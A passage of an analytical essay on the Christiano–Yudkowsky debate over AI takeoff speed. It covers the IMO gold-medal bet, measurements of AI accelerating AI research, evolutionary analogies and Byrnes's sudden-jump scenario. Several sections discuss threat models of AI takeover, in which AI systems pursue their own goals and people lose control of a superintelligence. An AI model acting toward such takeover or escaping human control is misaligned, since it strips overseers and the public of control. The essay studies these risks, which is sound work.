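Christiano had also written that losing the bet might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. He reasoned that an early gold medal would suggest that human effort and organisation held AI back more than the slow growth of computing power did. But he wrote that the bet was weak evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had invested in theorem proving and it had almost no trend to extrapolate.

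These statements are compatible, but the first describes a large update. Moving from 30% to 50% on a hard takeoff multiplies the odds by 2.3. Given his 8% forecast for gold, this implies he thought gold had about a 13% chance if a hard takeoff was coming and 6% if it wasn't. Without a gold, his 30% would have fallen only to about 28%.

The way AI reached gold supports a smaller update. Christiano had said he would update less if an AI won without being able to solve the hardest problems, and that is how it won. One commenter had also pointed out that a win in 2022 should count for more than one in 2025. The conditions Christiano described had also changed by 2025. Some of the world's richest laboratories were competing at theorem proving, and the 2024 silver had established a trend. Google DeepMind's score rose from 28 points to 35 in a year, and OpenAI reached 35 in the same month with a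 somewhat different method. The result was surprising by the expectations of 2022, but over the last two years it looks like rapid progress in a crowded field.

Even so, forecasts of a gold medal did not rise steadily. Manifold's estimate stood above 80% at one point before the 2025 contest, but shortly before the result, prices on prediction markets implied that gold was unlikely. Noam Brown of OpenAI described the company's system as the work of a small team with an idea that few people believed in. Whether that counts as a surprise from an uncrowded field or a normal project at a giant company depends on how one answers Kosoy's question about boundaries.

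Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medal revealed little about new abilities. Epoch, a research group that measures AI progress, used difficulty ratings by the US team's coach, Evan Chen, which run from about 5 to 50. The five problems that the systems solved in 2025 were rated between 5 and 25. Google's system had already solved a problem rated 30 from the US national competition, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 the year before. The remaining problem was rated 50, a level that only two other Olympiad problems had reached since 2000. The contest therefore had no problems in the range that would have revealed a new ability. Epoch did see progress in reliability, because the systems had one attempt at each problem and wrote five proofs without a logical gap.

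This is a good criticism of the medal as a measurement, and Christiano anticipated it when he wrote that the chance of gold would depend mostly on whether the problems were easy. It doesn't affect the bet, which was on gold, but it is another reason not to treat the summer of 2025 as the moment when AI suddenly became good at mathematics.

In the autumn of 2026, systems from OpenAI and Anthropic produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month, including solutions to famous open problems. Little more than a year earlier, the best systems had failed to find even the right answer to the hardest Olympiad problem. Epoch had claimed only that one contest couldn't show how far AI mathematics had come. The later results did show it, and anyone who had taken Epoch's doubts as a sign of slow progress would have been badly mistaken.

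AI's progress in mathematics supports each man in a different way. It was gradual at first. AI reached silver-medal level in olympiad mathematics with specialised programs and days of computing, then gold-medal level with general models in hours, and then moved on to research. Large, well-funded laboratories produced all of these results, as Christiano expected. But the last step was enormous by the standards of the field. Mathematics also fits Yudkowsky's warning that AI can become extraordinarily capable before it does much to the economy, since a proof needs no permit or factory. It is a poor guide to other work for the same reason, and because a computer can check a formal proof automatically.

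### Christiano's warning in 2026

By then Christiano had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that Christiano opened a series of lectures in Toronto that November by warning of a "high risk" that AI would take over within three years. He meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and people who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He put the chance of this happening in those three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible.

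A few days later, speaking as a private citizen, he gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel figures for the coming year. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said the risk of AI takeover was more like 10% than 1%, and well above 10% if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. He saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year on the current course. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, lists the burst of mathematical results among the things that changed his view.

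Christiano's gradual picture in 2021 also ended in an intelligence explosion, so neither this nor his current talk of a possible "rapid intelligence explosion" necessarily means he has conceded the argument about takeoff. He also never argued that gradual progress was safe. In the comments under the transcript, he wrote that he was predicting continuous and fairly predictable performance, "not that AI isn't risky or even that risk will emerge gradually".

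His new figures mostly concern danger and timing. Discussing recent evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, distinguishes believing that full automation will come sooner from believing that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. Neither belief determines the result of the doubling test. If superintelligence arrives in 2027 and world output doubles within the following year, no four-year doubling will have come first, and the takeoff will count as fast. If factories, laws and supply chains hold output back for a few years, the takeoff could still be slow by Christiano's definition, and people could lose control of the superintelligence long before economic statistics showed which kind of takeoff it was.

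## What the rise of human intelligence implies for AI

On 4 November 2021, after their forecasts had produced little disagreement, Yudkowsky suggested arguing about the past instead, because it is concrete and they could both look up the details. He chose human evolution, which he said looked, on its surface, much more like his picture than Christiano's, since one "corporation" had won the entire race for general intelligence with no competitors. Christiano agreed that evolution resembled Yudkowsky's view of AI more than his own in how much the winner took. He objected only to "no competitors", saying that humans had competitors who were "tens of millions of years behind", a reasonable gap for evolution but an enormous one for technology companies.

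### Why AI companies might stay closer together

Christiano expected a closer race in AI for several reasons. Companies copy each other's successes, which natural selection can't do across species. People can also form large coalitions by raising huge sums and hiring huge numbers of researchers, which has no parallel in the history of primates. He expected large coalitions to beat small ones systematically.

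Christiano added that more hardware can partly make up for worse software. He guessed that a year of software progress was worth about as much as doubling the hardware. A rival three years behind could then catch up with 2³ = 8 times as many chips, or 64 times as many if software progress doubled in speed. A small team with the best program would still need a lot of chips to compete. He allowed for an exception if adding people doesn't speed up innovation and some groups are far ahead of others. In that case, software developers could claim much of the money and influence from whoever owns the chips.

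Yudkowsky replied that the software industry between 1980 and 2000 seemed to falsify this model, because small teams kept beating big corporations. He thought this had become rarer mainly because of changes in regulation. Christiano asked for predictions instead of defending himself on this point. One reader of the transcript gave a better answer by proposing to count the start-ups that failed as well as those that won. If start-ups as a group earn 10% a year while the rest of the economy earns 5%, the difference is an ordinary reward for risk, but if they earn 100%, something is wrong with Christiano's model. The reader also noted that a handful of people can make a hit video game, but self-driving cars take billions of dollars.

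Another reader pointed out that no start-up had ever reached a trillion-dollar valuation within a decade. Anthropic, founded in 2021, was worth almost that much by June 2026, according to Fortune (2026), and has since passed it. So newcomers can still overtake giants. But Anthropic did so by becoming a large coalition itself, using billions of dollars' worth of outside money and chips, which is how Christiano expected the race to go.

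### Cheetahs and G

Yudkowsky doubted that good investors would have changed the outcome of human evolution. He described brains as factories for a mysterious product he called G. G can make other things, but it takes a lot of G to make anything better than the competition. A thousand years ago humans still weren't the fastest creatures on Earth, because beating a cheetah takes even more G than farming or building cities.

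Suppose a shrewd investor who cares only about speed takes over from natural selection and runs Cheetahs Inc. They can copy competitors and invest in whatever promises a return. They would work on muscles and tendons and envy the speed of falcons. Humans are slow, so the investor would have no reason to copy them until humans were already building cars.

Christiano found this confusing and worked out with Yudkowsky what stood for what. They agreed on the following:

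| Evolution | AI |
|---|---|
| Natural selection makes cheetahs faster | Engineers make robots more profitable |
| Natural selection makes a series of human ancestors smarter | Researchers build a series of more powerful AGIs |
| Early humans are too slow to be worth copying | Early AGIs are too unprofitable as robots to be worth copying |
| Humans finally build cars | A late AGI finally designs better robots |

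In this story the last AGI in the series also takes over the world. Yudkowsky said that if AI followed human history exactly, that AGI would be able to build more profitable robots only about an hour before it could take over. He did not think this was the most likely course, but he wanted Christiano to notice that it had happened once, with humans.

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about which comparison mattered. Yudkowsky was asking when an AGI can do a paying job better than specialised machines. He thought Christiano's view required this to happen early, because profit attracts the investment that keeps competitors close together. If small amounts of general intelligence earn nothing, the money goes to specialised machines, and AGI can arrive from a line of research that few people are funding.

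Christiano said that early profits would be sufficient for his view but not necessary. He cared about when AI could replace the people who design the robots. No human ancestor had the equivalent job of working on its successor's brain, so we can't learn from human evolution how useful an almost-human mind would have been at it. Christiano expected AGI to be mediocre before it was great, and the mediocre version to be "spectacularly valuable" for speeding up research, especially on AGI. His best guess was that this would start years before the singularity. Yudkowsky said that AI replacing humans at designing robots sounded to him as though the world was about to end or already had.

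I think both positions have a gap, because an AI can do much of a researcher's job long before it can do all of it.

 

### AI that speeds up AI research

The first careful measurements counted against Christiano's view. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had experienced open-source programmers do a random selection of their tasks with AI tools and the rest without. In early 2025 the tools made them 19% slower, although they believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. In a repeat with newer tools (METR 2026), ten of the original programmers were about 18% faster with AI, with a margin of error from 38% faster to 9% slower, and new recruits were about 4% faster. These figures probably understate the speedup, because between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and others refused to take part.

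The change was larger inside the laboratories. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, estimated how much this increases research output. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and coding and other work matter equally, eight times the code raises a researcher's output by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. Kwa settled on about 2.5, because AI probably helps less with the code that matters most. If AI-written code is also wordier, the figure could fall to about 2.

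Researchers who work 2.8 times as fast still have to wait for computers to run their experiments, so their laboratory's progress speeds up by less. Under a formula that Kwa takes from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, a 2.8-fold gain in labour speeds up research as a whole by a factor of 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8. This fits Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI had fallen "well short of" doubling the company's pace.

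It may have reached that mark by the autumn. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) recounts that METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Estimates of the speedup range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and the figure drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

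Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling in the pace of progress implies a much larger increase in researchers' speed. Progress also comes from larger training runs, so algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. Better algorithms in turn require both labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers must be working at the square of that rate, or four to nine times as fast. Cotra raises the estimate to roughly ten times because ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times, but this is weak support because the programmers in METR's first study judged their own speed so badly.

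Even the low estimates favour Christiano over Yudkowsky on the point that divided them. AI that can't take over the world is already useful for building better AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows how far apart the two abilities can be. METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research. The cheetah story has also been a poor account of investment. General language models overtook specialised translation software while still far from AGI, and they attracted vast sums long before they could threaten anyone.

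Christiano's prediction of "years" is less secure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, so the acceleration surprised even people who study it closely. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The period in which AI visibly speeds up research but hasn't taken it over would then last about two years. Yudkowsky's remark about the end of the world concerned AI fully replacing researchers, which hasn't happened yet. At OpenAI, agents finish 46% of the delegated research tasks that take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

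### A human brain in an elephant's body

The cheetah story also depends on human brains having been a poor investment for most of their history, which Christiano denied. He said human brains are great at basically everything, including moving a body. Yudkowsky replied that wrestling a chimpanzee unarmed or attacking an elephant with bare hands is famously ill-advised. Christiano answered that this has nothing to do with the elephant's brain.

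Christiano and Yudkowsky imagined a human brain in an elephant's body. Christiano expected this animal to beat an ordinary elephant, even without using tools, after a brief period of evolution to fit the brain to the body. He then decided that practice alone would probably be enough. Yudkowsky called this a strange viewpoint and wondered whether Christiano's whole position depended on it. The question matters because Christiano thinks that a brain suited to research resembles one suited to running a good factory robot. If so, progress on ordinary robots and progress towards AGI are largely the same work, and AGI is unlikely to come from a neglected branch of research.

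He predicted that people who know about animal intelligence would rate human brains far above those of other animals, including big cats, for dexterity, locomotion and similar tasks. But he made an exception for experts with a "weird pro-animal bias", which would make it easy to dismiss any who disagreed. Nobody appears to have surveyed experts to test the prediction.

His claim about hands has the strongest biological support. Among primates, species with larger brains tend to handle objects in more complex ways. Yudkowsky's example of wrestling a chimpanzee is weak evidence about brains, because chimpanzee muscle is more powerful than human muscle of the same size.

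Locomotion is harder to credit to a large brain, since a foal can run within hours of birth. Elephants are also a hard case, as Christiano suspected when he called them one of the closest calls. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human total of 86 billion. About 98% of them are in the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement. The elephant's cerebral cortex has only 5.6 billion neurons, while a human's has about 16 billion. A human brain transplanted into an elephant would probably be better at planning, but it would have far fewer neurons in the cerebellum to control the trunk.

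One reader cited an experiment in which mice given human glial cells, the support cells of the brain, learned mazes and other tasks faster than ordinary mice. This suggests that human brain tissue has advantages beyond size, but the experiment didn't test movement. Christiano's claim is plausible for learning new skills but unproven for a fight between elephants. He said that if he was wrong about this, the world would be more like Yudkowsky's picture, but that this alone wouldn't persuade him of a fast takeoff.

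### Horses and cars

During the cheetah exchange, Christiano said that nobody was investing in better cheetahs. Gwern objected in the comments that people had spent fortunes breeding better horses for thousands of years. Countries rose and fell by their cavalry, and aristocrats ruined themselves on racing. Breeders have raised horses' speeds by about a quarter since the mid-1800s, and the fastest quarter horses now reach 55 miles an hour, close to a cheetah's 60. But cars and aeroplanes became far faster than either animal, so anyone who had forecast transport by extending the steady improvement of horses would have been completely wrong.

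Christiano said he had meant only that natural selection isn't a human investor. He agreed that a faster-improving method often overtakes an older one, but pointed out that there were plenty of bad cars well before good ones. Another reader thought this made matters worse, because few people invest in the new method while it is bad, which leaves more room for sudden improvement once they switch.

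The history of cars supports Christiano's view. Karl Benz patented his motor car in 1886, and the number of horses in the United States kept rising into the 1910s. An investor who watched only horses would have been ruined, despite having decades to notice the change by watching cars. But much of that time went into building factories and roads, which a new AI method might not need.

### Byrnes's case for a sudden jump

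Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might imitate the brain, expects superintelligence to come from a new kind of AI that learns as the human brain does, not from language models, and argues that it will arrive with almost no warning. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) defends a version of the scenario long associated with Yudkowsky, in which a small team's system goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little computing power. Byrnes thinks that once such a system does anything impressive that language models can't, only about 0 to 30 person-years of research will separate it from superintelligence. A thousand researchers could do 30 person-years of work in eleven days if they could divide it perfectly.

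Byrnes thinks small amounts of G have been useful so far because language models imitate human writing, and so pick up useful skills before they can work much out for themselves. A brain-like system would have to build up its understanding from scratch, like AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Most of the work would go into making it useful at all, and making it superhuman would take little more. He also believes that intelligence has a fairly simple core, in the cortex, and that once researchers understand it in outline, some 100,000 neuroscience papers will help them fill in the details quickly.

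Greenblatt replied that people would first have a weaker version of the new method and would combine it with language models, so its early gains would blend into existing trends. A simple core doesn't guarantee quick progress either. One could explain the core of a language model in about thirty pages, yet getting from there to today's systems took years. He estimated from AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, that going from a skilled human's level at Go to far beyond the best human takes 30 to 300 times as much computing power. He therefore expects someone with a huge data centre to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming computer.

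Another commenter added that evolution improves brains in small steps, so each part of the human design must have been useful when it appeared. A critic replied that inventors developed the steam engine through a series of cruder machines that all worked, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. This is a good reply, but it applies more to researchers who copy the brain than to those who improve their systems by trial and error.

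Greenblatt has the stronger case about the basement. Large laboratories already have AI that speeds up their research, so they are well placed to find a new method first or to copy it quickly. But that AI would also shorten the time between the weak version of the method and the strong one. If Cotra's tenfold figure is right, a researcher can now do a year's work in about five weeks, and the year of warning Greenblatt expects could shrink too.
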